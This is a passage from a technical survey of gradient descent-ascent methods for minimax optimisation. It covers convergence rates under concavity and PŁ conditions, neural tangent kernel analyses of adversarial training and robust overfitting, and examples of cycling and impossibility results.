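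Lin and colleagues extend their results to cases where f itself has kinks, such as losses of networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. The bounds are then 1/ε⁶ for strongly concave problems, up to logarithmic factors, and 1/ε⁸ for concave ones, with or without noise. These results still assume that adding some multiple of ‖x‖² makes f convex in x. This fails for −|x|, and Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out that ReLU networks can violate the assumption. Under their alternative criterion, some weighted average of gradients from points within a small distance of (x, y) must be small. Their methods don't need the convexity assumption, but they estimate gradients from function values, and the bound for the simplest method grows with the cube of the number of variables, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for a million weights.

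### What "global" means here

The theorems are global only in the sense that they hold from any starting point. They guarantee an iterate at which Φ is approximately stationary, but this iterate need not be a local minimum of Φ, let alone a global one.

The constants also grow without bound as the concavity in y vanishes. Halving μ doubles κ, which roughly quadruples both the required r and the number of steps. Once κ exceeds about 1/ε², the bound for merely concave problems is smaller. That bound is finite because y is confined to a bounded set, and it grows with the square of the set's diameter. For the function xy with y unrestricted, Φ is infinite everywhere except at x = 0, so neither theorem applies.

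### An averaging anchor for x

A very large r suppresses oscillation by making x slow. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, suppress it by tying x to an average of its own past. Their smoothed GDA applies alternating updates to

f(x, y) + (p/2)‖x − v‖²,

where the anchor v follows x through v(k+1) = v(k) + b(x(k+1) − v(k)). With b = 1, the anchor coincides with x at the start of every step and the method is plain Alt-GDA. With a small b, the anchor holds x back whenever it moves quickly.

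For p > 3L, the added term makes the objective strongly convex in x, so the problem is much easier for a fixed anchor v. Its solution in x is the point w that minimises Φ(w) + (p/2)‖w − v‖². If x is close to this point, moving v towards x is approximately a gradient step of size b/p on a Moreau envelope of Φ. The slow descent happens in v, while x and y can use step sizes of similar order. On the unconstrained objective xy, the anchored method converges with small steps for every p > 0, whereas Alt-GDA cycles.

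For general nonconvex-concave problems, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues prove that smoothed GDA needs at most order 1/ε⁴ steps, with b of order ε². This bound can't be compared directly with the 1/ε⁶ bound for plain GDA, because the two use different criteria. Smoothed GDA finds a pair (x, y) at which both players' gradients are small, after allowing for the constraints. Lin and colleagues show that such a pair gives an ε-stationary point of Φ, which is the criterion for plain GDA, if the pair's accuracy is of order ε². Using that conversion alone, smoothed GDA would need order 1/ε⁸ steps to meet plain GDA's criterion. Converting in the other direction takes little extra computation, so plain GDA needs order 1/ε⁶ steps to meet smoothed GDA's criterion, and smoothed GDA is faster by that measure.

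The rate improves to 1/ε² when minimising the largest of finitely many smooth functions, such as the worst loss over several groups of people. Here y is a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This result holds if x stays in a bounded region and, at each solution, every function with zero weight lies strictly below the maximum. In that case b no longer has to shrink with ε, although the theorem gives no formula for how small b must be. *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (2025) reports that a variance-reduced version of smoothed GDA needs order 1/ε⁴ sampled gradients when the objective is an average over a finite data set.

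### Replacing concavity with the PŁ inequality

The two-timescale argument needs gradient ascent to find a best response reliably, and the PŁ inequality in y is enough for that, even without concavity. Problems that satisfy this inequality in y but may be nonconvex in x are called NC-PŁ. In these problems, the same x can have many best responses, but Φ is still 2κL-smooth.

In *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021) analysed Alt-GDA and smoothed GDA, which they call Smoothed-AGDA, on this class. The table gives the order of the number of gradient evaluations needed to reduce the norm of the gradient of Φ, or of its envelope in the NC-C case, to at most ε.

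| Method | Problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-GDA | NC-SC | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ with large batches |
| Sim-GDA | NC-C | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |
| Alt-GDA | NC-PŁ | κ²/ε² | κ⁴/ε⁴ |
| Smoothed-AGDA | NC-PŁ | κ/ε² | κ²/ε⁴ |

The last two rows need only one sample per step. For κ = 100 and small ε, the anchor reduces the order of the bound by a factor of 100 with exact gradients and 10,000 with noisy ones. Ha has since proved the Alt-GDA rates for Sim-GDA as well. Methods with nested loops have even better rates on the narrower classes but are more complicated to implement. Lin and colleagues cite rates of √κ/ε² for NC-SC problems and 1/ε³ for NC-C problems, up to logarithmic factors.

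A much stronger result holds if f also satisfies a PŁ inequality in x, with constant μₓ. Let y* be a best response to x. Then

‖∇Φ(x)‖² = ‖∇ₓf(x, y*)‖² ≥ 2μₓ(f(x, y*) − min over x′ of f(x′, y*)) ≥ 2μₓ(Φ(x) − min Φ).

The last step holds because f(x′, y*) never exceeds Φ(x′). Φ therefore satisfies the PŁ inequality too, so each of its stationary points is a global minimum. *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (Yang, Kiyavash and He, 2020) proves that Alt-GDA then converges linearly from any starting point, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. With noisy gradients, the rate is slower than linear. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (2021) proves a matching exponential rate in continuous time, using one Lyapunov function for each player.

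The two-sided condition is hard to satisfy because it has to hold in x for every y. For example, x² + 3 sin² x satisfies the PŁ inequality, but adding the coupling term xy breaks it. At y = −3, the sum has a local minimum near x = 2.7 that is higher than its global minimum near x = 0.4. Global convergence can also be proved using hidden convexity, in which f is convex-concave in quantities that the parameters control, but not in the parameters themselves. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) notes that plain GDA can still cycle or diverge in such games, and that the first convergence guarantees assumed strict or strong hidden convexity.

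### From stationary points to equilibria

Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, asked which stationary points Sim-GDA reaches on NC-SC and NC-PŁ problems. Their convergence proof uses the potential function

Φ(x) − cf(x, y) = (1 − c)Φ(x) + c(Φ(x) − f(x, y)),

which combines the value of Φ with the gap between y and a best response. If 0 < c ≤ 1/7, r ≥ κ²/c and the steps are small enough, this quantity falls at every step until GDA reaches a stationary point. It therefore rules out cycles.

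Strong concavity also rules out attracting points that are not local minimax points, which can occur in general nonconvex-nonconcave problems. With one x and one y, the determinant of the linearised system has the same sign as the curvature of Φ, so a strict maximum of Φ is unstable at every ratio r. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues prove more generally that a stationary point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium never attracts GDA, whatever the ratio. GDA converges to strictly unstable points only from a set of starting points with zero volume, so they conclude that it converges to a strict local minimax point from almost every start.

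This is a better outcome than approximate stationarity, but the theorem assumes exact gradients and that no eigenvalue at an unstable stationary point lies on the imaginary axis. The iterates must also stay bounded, a condition missing from the published statement. For example, log(1 + e⁻ˣ) − y²/2 has no equilibrium, and x goes to infinity.

The extension to NC-PŁ problems is narrower than it appears. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues state that the PŁ inequality makes A positive definite at every stationary point, but the inequality allows flat directions. For example, −y₁² satisfies it as a function of y₁ and y₂, although it does not depend on y₂. A flat direction gives the linearised system a zero eigenvalue, which the theorem's eigenvalue assumption excludes. In effect, the theorem covers problems with isolated best responses, whereas large networks usually have families of equivalent weights.

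There is no rate of convergence to the equilibrium either. GDA reaches an approximate stationary point in order 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, but it may then stay near an unstable one for a long time. Even in ordinary minimisation, gradient descent can take exponentially long to leave such a region.

### Guarantees for a single run

Most of the bounds for noisy gradients concern an average over many hypothetical runs, but a practitioner may be able to do only one. If the expected squared gradient is ε², Markov's inequality says that the gradient exceeds ε/√q with probability at most q. To guarantee accuracy ε with failure probability q, we must therefore replace ε by ε√q in the bound. A bound of order 1/ε⁴ becomes 1/(q²ε⁴), which is 10,000 times as large for q = 1%.

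Direct analysis gives far better bounds if large errors in the gradient are very rare. For Smoothed-AGDA on NC-PŁ problems, Laguel and Aybat (2024), in *High-probability complexity guarantees for nonconvex minimax problems*, proved that order

Lκ²σ²/ε⁴ + (κ/ε²)(L + σ² log(1/q))

sampled gradients are enough with probability at least 1 − q. The failure probability appears only in a logarithm, and only in the term that matters less at high accuracy. Ha (2026), in *High Probability Convergence Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, proved the first such guarantees for GDA itself, on both NC-PŁ and NC-C problems. The rates match the best known ones for averages over runs, provided that the noise is subgaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

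Ha showed that GDA has no high-probability guarantee in general under heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, restores the guarantee. But clipping isn't always necessary for convergence on average. Zhu, Xu and Ji (2026), in *The Role of Gradient Modification in Heavy-Tailed Nonconvex Stochastic Min-Max Optimization*, assume only that the p-th power of the error has a finite mean, for some p between 1 and 2. The variance may then be infinite, so even one GDA step can make the expected squared gradient infinite. Expectations of lower powers can remain finite, and Zhu and colleagues use them to prove that unmodified GDA converges on NC-SC and NC-C problems.

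For strongly concave problems, clipping still improves the exponent. The bound for GDA is of order ε to the power −2p/(p − 1), and the bound for Ha's clipped method is of order ε to the power −(3p − 2)/(p − 1). At p = 1.5 these are 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁵. For merely concave problems, both methods have the exponent −(6p − 4)/(p − 1), which gives 1/ε¹⁰ at p = 1.5. In that case, clipping makes individual runs less likely to fail but doesn't improve the known rate.

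## Wide neural networks and adversarial training

When x holds the weights of a neural network, f is a complicated function of x but often a simple function of the network's outputs. In a very wide network, the outputs respond almost linearly to small changes in the weights. Several analyses therefore track the outputs instead of the weights during training.

### One network and its tangent kernel

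Suppose a network with weights θ produces one number h(uᵢ) for each training input uᵢ, with target vᵢ and loss ½ Σ (h(uᵢ) − vᵢ)². Let e be the vector of errors h(uᵢ) − vᵢ, and let J now stand for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀe. Multiplying this by J gives the change in the outputs to first order, so

e(k+1) = (I − ηK(k)) e(k), with K(k) = J(k)J(k)ᵀ.

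K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its (i, j) entry measures how much a step that fits example j changes the prediction for example i. The equation is exact if h is linear in the weights, and otherwise omits terms of order η². Since J changes as the weights move, the system is LTV. In *Controlled Descent Training* (2023), Andersson, Varga and colleagues write training in this form to apply control theory. They freeze K at its current value and use eigenvalues to test stability. In the infinite-width limit, with suitable random initialisation and small steps, K stays at its initial value, so the system becomes LTI.

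K(k) is always symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If its eigenvalues stay between m > 0 and M, and η is at most 1/M, then every step multiplies ‖e‖ by at most 1 − ηm, because the symmetric matrix I − ηK(k) stretches no vector by more than its spectral radius. However quickly K changes, ‖e‖ is a common Lyapunov function for all these matrices, which rules out the growth that products of stable matrices can produce.

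The condition m > 0 matters. Andersson and colleagues give the example of two identical inputs, which make two rows of K equal and one eigenvalue zero. If the inputs have different labels, no amount of training removes the error.

### Two networks break the symmetry

Now let two networks with single outputs a = F(θ) and b = G(φ) play the game f = a²/2 + 10ab − b²/2. Each network has its own kernel, here a positive number, and with small equal steps the outputs follow

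da/dt = −K_F (a + 10b), db/dt = K_G (10a − b).

The coupling enters the two equations with opposite signs, so the matrix of this system is not symmetric. For any fixed positive kernels, the outputs still converge to zero, because the Lyapunov function a²/K_F + b²/K_G decreases at the rate 2(a² + b²). But this function is different for each pair of kernels.

Changing kernels can therefore cause divergence. With K_F = 1 and K_G = 2, trajectories stretch along the b axis, and with the values swapped they stretch along the a axis. If the kernels switch between these two pairs each time the trajectory crosses an axis, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 19% every quarter turn. Real kernels are unlikely to switch in this pattern, but the example shows why bounding the kernels' eigenvalues is not enough for proofs about games. Such proofs must also limit how the kernels change, or use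 a different Lyapunov function.

*When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (Cao, So et al., 2026) found a similar loss of guaranteed progress in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. The residuals r are the amounts by which the network violates the equation. In the adversarial version, a discriminator learns to distinguish these residuals from zero, and they follow dr/dt = Kγ, where γ depends on the slope of the discriminator at each residual. In ordinary training on squared residuals, γ is proportional to −r, so ½‖r‖² cannot rise. With a discriminator, the rate of change of ½‖r‖² is rᵀKγ, which can be positive or negative.

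Cao and colleagues varied the ratio of generator to discriminator updates from 1000:1 to 1:1000 on a two-dimensional Laplace equation and found the lowest errors at intermediate ratios. An undertrained discriminator gives unreliable gradients, and an overtrained one may give gradients close to zero. In the theory for strongly concave problems, by contrast, a faster maximising player may slow training but does not make its gradients less useful.

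### The kernel under attack

In adversarial training, the network takes its gradient at attacked inputs ũᵢ, but its clean predictions change too. Let J̃ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at the attacked inputs, and ẽ the errors there. With small steps and a suitable unit of time, the weights change at the rate −J̃ᵀẽ, so the clean outputs change at the rate

dh/dt = −JJ̃ᵀẽ.

*Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) derives this equation and calls JJ̃ᵀ the mixed tangent kernel. Its (i, j) entry compares clean input i with attacked input j, while its (j, i) entry compares clean input j with attacked input i. These entries generally differ, so the kernel is not symmetric, and clean errors may rise during training. The equation holds for any attack algorithm, but it is not a closed system because the attacked inputs depend on the current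 weights.

Suppose we track the robust loss ½‖ẽ‖² and every attack is a unique exact maximum. A small movement of the attack away from its maximum then does not change the loss to first order, so the robust loss changes at the rate −ẽᵀJ̃J̃ᵀẽ. The matrix J̃J̃ᵀ is again symmetric, and the rate is never positive, so the robust loss never increases. This is gradient descent on Φ, written in terms of the outputs. The guarantee does not hold if the attacks are inexact.

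How much the kernel changes in practice is an empirical question. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several ascent steps and keeps the perturbation within the allowed set, here changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. During training they computed the kernel on the current batch, attacked where applicable, and compared kernels from different times by

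1 − ⟨K, K′⟩/(‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

treating each matrix as one long vector. This distance ignores changes in overall size, which they measured separately.

In both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. In adversarial training it rotated further but settled much earlier, with almost no rotation or growth after a few epochs. In standard training it kept growing, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were similar.

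These measurements support treating the kernel as almost constant late in adversarial training, but not from initialisation, because the kernel rotates substantially early on. Training is not guaranteed to converge even when the kernel on attacked inputs has settled, because the attacks can keep changing.

### Wide networks and robust overfitting

Long adversarial training often makes a network less robust on new images while it continues to fit the training set. Rice and colleagues reported this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Fu and Wang (2023) explain it with a constant kernel in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*.

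They first replace the usual limit on the size of a perturbation. Each attack starts at the clean input and follows the loss gradient for a fixed time S, at a speed sᵢ(t) that controls its strength. In the linearised network, this multiplies the error on example i by

wᵢ(t) = exp(cᵢ sᵢ(t) S),

where cᵢ is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to that input at initialisation. Let W(t) be the diagonal matrix of these factors. Then the clean errors follow

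de/dt = −K W(t) e.

In this model, the attack only gives each example a weight. Examples that are easier to attack have larger weights. Now let k(u) be the vector of kernel values between a new input u and the training inputs. The prediction there changes at the rate −k(u)ᵀW(t)e, which equals k(u)ᵀK⁻¹ de/dt. Integrating gives

h(u) at time t = h(u) at time 0 − k(u)ᵀK⁻¹(e(0) − e(t)).

The attacks affect the prediction only through the remaining error e(t). Once this error reaches zero, the network makes the same predictions as one trained without attacks. Fu and Wang conclude that early stopping helps because training ends while the attacks still influence the predictions.

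The published solution is e(t) = exp(−KΞ(t)) e(0), where Ξ(t) is the integral of W. This is exact if the ratios between the weights stay fixed over time, but usually not otherwise, because the matrices KW(t) at different times do not commute. Even when the formula fails, the errors decay to zero exponentially for any nonnegative schedule of attack strengths if K is positive definite, because eᵀK⁻¹e falls at the rate 2eᵀW(t)e and every weight is at least 1.

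The model of the attack is a weaker point. When the clean error on an example is zero, the gradient of the squared loss is also zero, so an attack that starts at the clean input never moves. Standard PGD starts at a random nearby point and can still find an error, so attacks need not stop affecting real adversarial training in this way. The argument about overfitting also does not prove that a network of fixed width reaches the same limit as the linearised network. The theorem that justifies linearisation covers any fixed training time as the width tends to infinity, but the argument then lets the training time of the linearised network tend to infinity.

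Fu and Wang also built Adv-NTK, which tunes the diagonal entries of Ξ directly to resist attacks on held-out images. They trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 of them held out for this tuning, and measured accuracy on test images under PGD attacks of up to 8/255:

| Architecture | Ordinary network, adversarial training | Infinite width, no attacks in training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
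| 3 fully connected layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the ten-layer ordinary network learned nothing useful. The results show that controlling how far each training error shrinks can make an infinitely wide network much more robust, but the experiments do not test whether the same mechanism causes robust overfitting in ordinary networks.

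### Restarted attacks as approximate best responses

GDA on the adversarial training objective would store a perturbation for every training example and update it with one ascent step each time the example came up. Practical adversarial training instead starts a new attack for every batch, takes several ascent steps, uses the resulting images for one weight update and discards them. The maximising player therefore doesn't lag behind the weights, and the outer loop is gradient descent on Φ with an error that depends on how well the attack maximises the loss.

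*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that this nested scheme converges to an approximate solution for any attack that comes within ε of the maximum, under a PŁ-type condition on the maximising player. Without such a condition, the weight gradient can be inaccurate even when the loss is nearly maximal, because two very different perturbations can produce almost equal losses but move the weights in different directions. Strong concavity rules this out. If the gradient with respect to the perturbation has length at most g, the perturbation is within g/μ of the worst one, and the error in the weight gradient is at most Lg/μ.

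Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) used this bound in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* to prove that a faster training method, You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), converges. They treat the layers of a network as successive times in a control system. The attacker disturbs the initial state, and the trainer chooses the controls, which are the weights. Backpropagation computes the costate, which measures how sensitive the final loss is to the state at each layer. The perturbation directly affects only the first layer, so YOPO can freeze the costate of the later layers for some of its steps. For each attack, it runs a full backpropagation m times, and after each one it takes n ascent steps with that costate frozen, which take little compute.

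Their theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the robust loss over N weight updates by a term of order 1/√N plus a constant multiple of

A q^(mn) + B (n − 1)²,

where q < 1. The 1/√N term comes from random batches and vanishes in long runs. The other two remain. The first is the error from stopping the attack early, and the second comes from using an outdated costate. More backpropagations always improve the bound, but beyond some point more cheap steps make it worse. On MNIST, with m = 5 and m = 10, Seidman and colleagues found that robust accuracy after ten epochs indeed fell quickly once n was too large. With n = 1, the second term is zero and the method is an ordinary multi-step attack.

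The bound is more useful for describing this trade-off than for predicting accuracy. B contains C², and in the proof the constant C grows exponentially with depth. If each layer can double distances, a ten-layer network gives C² ≈ 2 × 10²². The theorem also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation δ. Subtracting a large enough multiple of ‖δ‖² from a smooth loss ensures strong concavity, but adversarial training usually limits the size of δ instead. The assumption then fails even for logistic regression, whose loss is convex in δ. The worst perturbation lies on the boundary of the allowed set, where the gradient is not zero.

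If the attacker can only choose weights y on a fixed list of candidate images, the loss is linear in y and therefore concave. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) tests this formulation on 20 MNIST images, with ten candidates for each and one set of weights shared by all the images. Its convolutional network has 11,978 parameters and uses ReLU and max pooling, which are not smooth, so the method's theory does not cover it. The experiment measures how much computation it takes to reach an approximate stationary point, but does not test robustness to new attacks.

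According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of a wide network for a suitable time finds the best robust weights within a small neighbourhood of the initial ones. These weights may not be the best overall, and Fu and Wang's analysis suggests that longer training may undo the robustness. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent on high-dimensional problems.

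### Hidden convexity

The two-network game above has hidden convexity, since f is strongly convex in a and strongly concave in b. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Deep Patel and Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove convergence of Alt-GDA for two wide networks that play games of the form

f = I₁(a) + aᵀBb − I₂(b), with a = F(θ) and b = G(φ),

where a and b collect the networks' outputs on all the training data, and I₁ and I₂ are smooth and strongly convex.

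Their argument starts from the chain rule. The gradient with respect to θ is J_Fᵀ∇ₐf, so its squared length is at least σ²‖∇ₐf‖², where σ is the smallest singular value of J_F and σ² the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. Strong convexity in a gives

‖∇_θ f‖² ≥ σ²‖∇ₐf‖² ≥ 2μσ² (f − min over a of f).

No choice of θ can do better than the best a, so f satisfies the PŁ inequality in θ with constant μσ². The same reasoning gives a PŁ inequality in φ. Under these two inequalities, Alt-GDA converges linearly by the theorem of Yang, Kiyavash and He. Simultaneous updates with equal step sizes can diverge under the same conditions.

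The difficulty is that σ may shrink towards zero as the weights move. If J_F changes by at most β times the distance moved, σ keeps at least half its initial value within a radius R = σ/(2β) of the initial weights. The proof must therefore show that training never leaves this region. In ordinary minimisation, one can add up the steps directly. For Alt-GDA, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use the potential

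P = (Φ(θ) − f*) + λ(Φ(θ) − f(θ, φ)),

where f* is the value at the equilibrium and λ is a positive constant. While both PŁ inequalities hold, P shrinks by a fixed factor c < 1 per step, and the distance that the weights move at step t is at most a constant times c^(t/2)√P(0). Summing this geometric series bounds the length of the whole path by a constant times √P(0)/(1 − √c). If that is less than R, training can never reach the edge of the region, so the PŁ inequalities hold throughout. The step sizes are 1/L for the maximising player and μ_φ²/(18L³) for the minimising one, where μ_φ is the PŁ constant in φ, which gives a ratio r = 18(L/μ_φ)².

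This does not require a constant kernel, only one that stays well away from singular. It does require a small enough P(0) relative to R², and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that such a start is already mildly close to equilibrium. Width helps because it increases σ and hence R. For n training examples with d input coordinates each, their theorem needs a hidden layer of order

μ²n³/d,

up to logarithmic factors, with a suitably scaled Gaussian initialisation. With μ = 1 and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this is about 41 billion hidden units, or 125 trillion weights in the first layer, before any constants. For ordinary minimisation, a width of order n^1.5 suffices in one result they cite.

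The exponent 3 is less certain than the argument behind it, because the proof has two errors and correcting them may require wider networks. First, the path-length constant includes a term 20/μ_φ from the maximising player's steps, which the published simplification omits. The proof then makes the minimising player's steps smaller, but this does not reduce the term. Second, the radius combines the larger of the two networks' σ values with the smaller β, but it must use the smaller σ and the larger β to keep both networks well-conditioned.

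### Optimising the inputs instead

The same method applies when the weights are random and fixed and the players choose the inputs to their networks, which is closer to an attacker searching for a harmful input. The game is f = aᵀBb + (ε/2)‖a‖² − (ε/2)‖b‖². According to the stated theorem, if the random weights are suitably scaled, Alt-GDA reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as the width grows. The stated number of steps is of order (1/ε) log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors.

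This proof also has a gap. It bounds the smallest singular value of a product of matrices from below by the product of their smallest singular values. This bound fails when the second weight matrix has more columns than rows, because that matrix then maps some nonzero vectors to zero. With one input and one output, the derivative is a sum of independent terms with random signs, so it grows like the square root of the width, not the width. For a width of 10,000 and weights of variance 1 in both layers, with the input near zero, the claimed lower bound is about 310, but the derivative is typically around 50.

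In the small supporting experiment, two networks with five inputs each played rock-paper-scissors, and the plotted trajectories of Alt-GDA reached the equilibrium. But the test was easy, because the regularisation pulled both players towards equal probabilities for the three actions, which is the equilibrium of this game.

### Distance from real GANs and classifiers

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis identify depth as the main gap between their theorem and practice. The theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer, but practical networks are usually deep and have layers of fixed width. The theorem also requires smooth activations such as GeLU. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect the proof to extend to ReLU.

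The required form of the game is at least as restrictive. They list GANs and adversarial example generation as applications of hidden convexity, but neither fits the theorem as stated. The original GAN objective is linear in the generator's distribution, so it is not strongly convex in it, and the generator network outputs samples from that distribution rather than its density. In adversarial example generation, the attacker's output becomes the classifier's input, so the loss depends on one network applied to the other's output, not on a bilinear product of two separate outputs.

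## Cycles, lower bounds and hardness results

Every global guarantee in the last three sections assumes something about f, such as strong concavity in y, a PŁ inequality or very wide networks. Without such an assumption, GDA may never converge. Changing the algorithm fixes some of these failures, but others affect every algorithm.

### Attracting cycles around a bad stationary point

The cycling on xy is fragile, because a tiny curvature term turns it into convergence or divergence. A different small term makes it robust. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study

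f = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with c small and positive.

Both gradients vanish only at the origin. With very small equal steps, GDA follows dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + c(y − y³), so

½ d(x² + y²)/dt = c(y² − y⁴).

For small c the trajectory is almost a circle of some radius R, on which y² averages R²/2 and y⁴ averages 3R⁴/8. The two terms balance at R² = 4/3. Smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink, so every starting point except the origin leads to a limit cycle near this radius.

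Changing the step-size ratio does not help. At ratio r, eliminating x gives

d²y/dt² − rc(1 − 3y²) dy/dt + ry = 0,

which is van der Pol's equation, a textbook model of self-sustained oscillation. It has an attracting cycle for every positive r and c. The min-max problem does have a solution at x = 0, where the best responses are y = 1 and y = −1. But the gradient in x is not zero at either response, so GDA would not stay there.

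Extragradient converges when the objective is xy, but on f it can get stuck in the same cycle. With a constant step h, it damps rotation at a rate of about h/2, while f pushes outwards near the origin at a rate of c/2, so the cycle persists if h is below about c. With a longer step, extragradient can converge to the origin, where the maximising player is at a local minimum. For noisy gradients and suitably decreasing steps, Hsieh and colleagues proved that GDA, extragradient, the optimistic method and their alternating versions all eventually follow the same continuous-time flow. If these methods start close enough to an attracting cycle and use small enough steps, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. In experiments, Adam and several second-order methods also failed on f.

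A stationary point that attracts GDA may still be hard to reach. In another example from Hsieh and colleagues, an unstable cycle surrounds such a point near (0.08, 0.41), and a stable cycle lies farther out. Runs that start outside the unstable cycle go to the stable one, and noise tends to drive runs near the point away from it. Because f curves upwards in y at this point, it is an equilibrium only if the maximising player commits first, though Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable.

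### No reasonable algorithm converges on every game

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, asked whether any better algorithm could guarantee convergence. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it can stop only where every player's gradient is zero and if, from almost every starting point, it avoids strict maxima, where each player would gain by moving in any direction.

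Letcher then constructed a two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. Both players' losses go to infinity as the parameters do, so divergence is the worst outcome for both. A reasonable algorithm must either diverge or keep moving forever. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because each player's loss also has a private term. In a strictly zero-sum game, the losses cannot both go to infinity, because one falls whenever the other rises.

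For the zero-sum case, Letcher gives

f = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Under the GDA flow with r = 1,

½ d(x² + y²)/dt = x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴.

The right side is positive when x² + y² lies between 0 and 1, and negative when it exceeds 2. Every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin therefore ends up in the ring where x² + y² is between 1 and 2, which contains no stationary point. Letcher proved that, for small enough constant learning rates, Sim-GDA, Alt-GDA, extragradient, the optimistic method, consensus optimisation and several other algorithms stay bounded on this function but almost surely fail to converge.

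For such an algorithm, no continuous function that is bounded below can decrease at every step, so no Lyapunov function exists. Adding an equilibrium does not guarantee convergence either. Letcher modified the first game in a tiny region around the origin so that the region contains a strict minimum for both players. A reasonable algorithm then misses this minimum with probability as close to 1 as desired, because random starts rarely land in the region. Both papers leave open whether real GANs contain such cycles.

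### Circling a saddle under PŁ conditions

In both explicit examples, y = 0 is stationary for the maximising player at x = 0 but is not a best response. A PŁ inequality in y rules this out. If f also satisfies a PŁ inequality in x, the theorem of Yang, Kiyavash and He guarantees that Alt-GDA converges from any start, provided that the maximising player takes much longer steps. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, proved that the two inequalities do not guarantee convergence from every start at r = 1. He constructed a function that satisfies both and has a single stationary point, a saddle. The flow converges to the saddle from nearby starts but circles it forever from some starts farther out.

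The construction begins with a simpler test for the PŁ inequality. On a closed interval, a nonconstant smooth function satisfies the inequality exactly when it curves upwards wherever its slope is zero. For f(x, y) on a square, it is enough that f curves upwards in x wherever ∂f/∂x = 0 and downwards in y wherever ∂f/∂y = 0. At these points the level lines of f, along which f is constant, are horizontal or vertical. Mourrat therefore drew the level lines first and chose the values of f afterwards.

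The level lines follow the vector field

v = ((γy − x) p, (γx + y) q), with γ ≈ 0.253,

where p and q are positive functions of x and y. Whatever p and q are, the level lines are vertical only on the line x = γy and horizontal only on the line y = −γx. Each level line crosses this pair of lines exactly once, except for those that run into the origin. Choosing the values of f on the pair therefore determines f everywhere. Mourrat gave it the values of the quadratic γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2.

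Near the origin p = q = 1, and f is exactly this quadratic. It has strict curvature in both variables, so the flow spirals into the saddle. Farther out, p and q change smoothly into quadratic functions for which

v = (−∂E/∂x, ∂E/∂y)/6, with E = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴.

The constant γ solves γ³ + γ² + γ = 1/3. With this value, the inner and outer fields are vertical and horizontal on the same two lines. Since GDA moves in the direction (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y),

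dE/dt = −(∂E/∂x)(∂f/∂x) + (∂E/∂y)(∂f/∂y) = 6 v·∇f = 0.

The last step holds because v is tangent to the level lines of f and ∇f is perpendicular to them. So E stays constant along the flow. The level curves of E are closed loops around the origin, shaped like rounded squares tilted by 22.5 degrees, and the flow circles them forever.

Strong convexity in x does not prevent this. Mourrat replaced f by F = e^(βf)/β, which has the same level lines. Its gradient is e^(βf)∇f, so the flow follows the same paths at a different speed. The curvature in x becomes

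∂²F/∂x² = (∂²f/∂x² + β(∂f/∂x)²) e^(βf).

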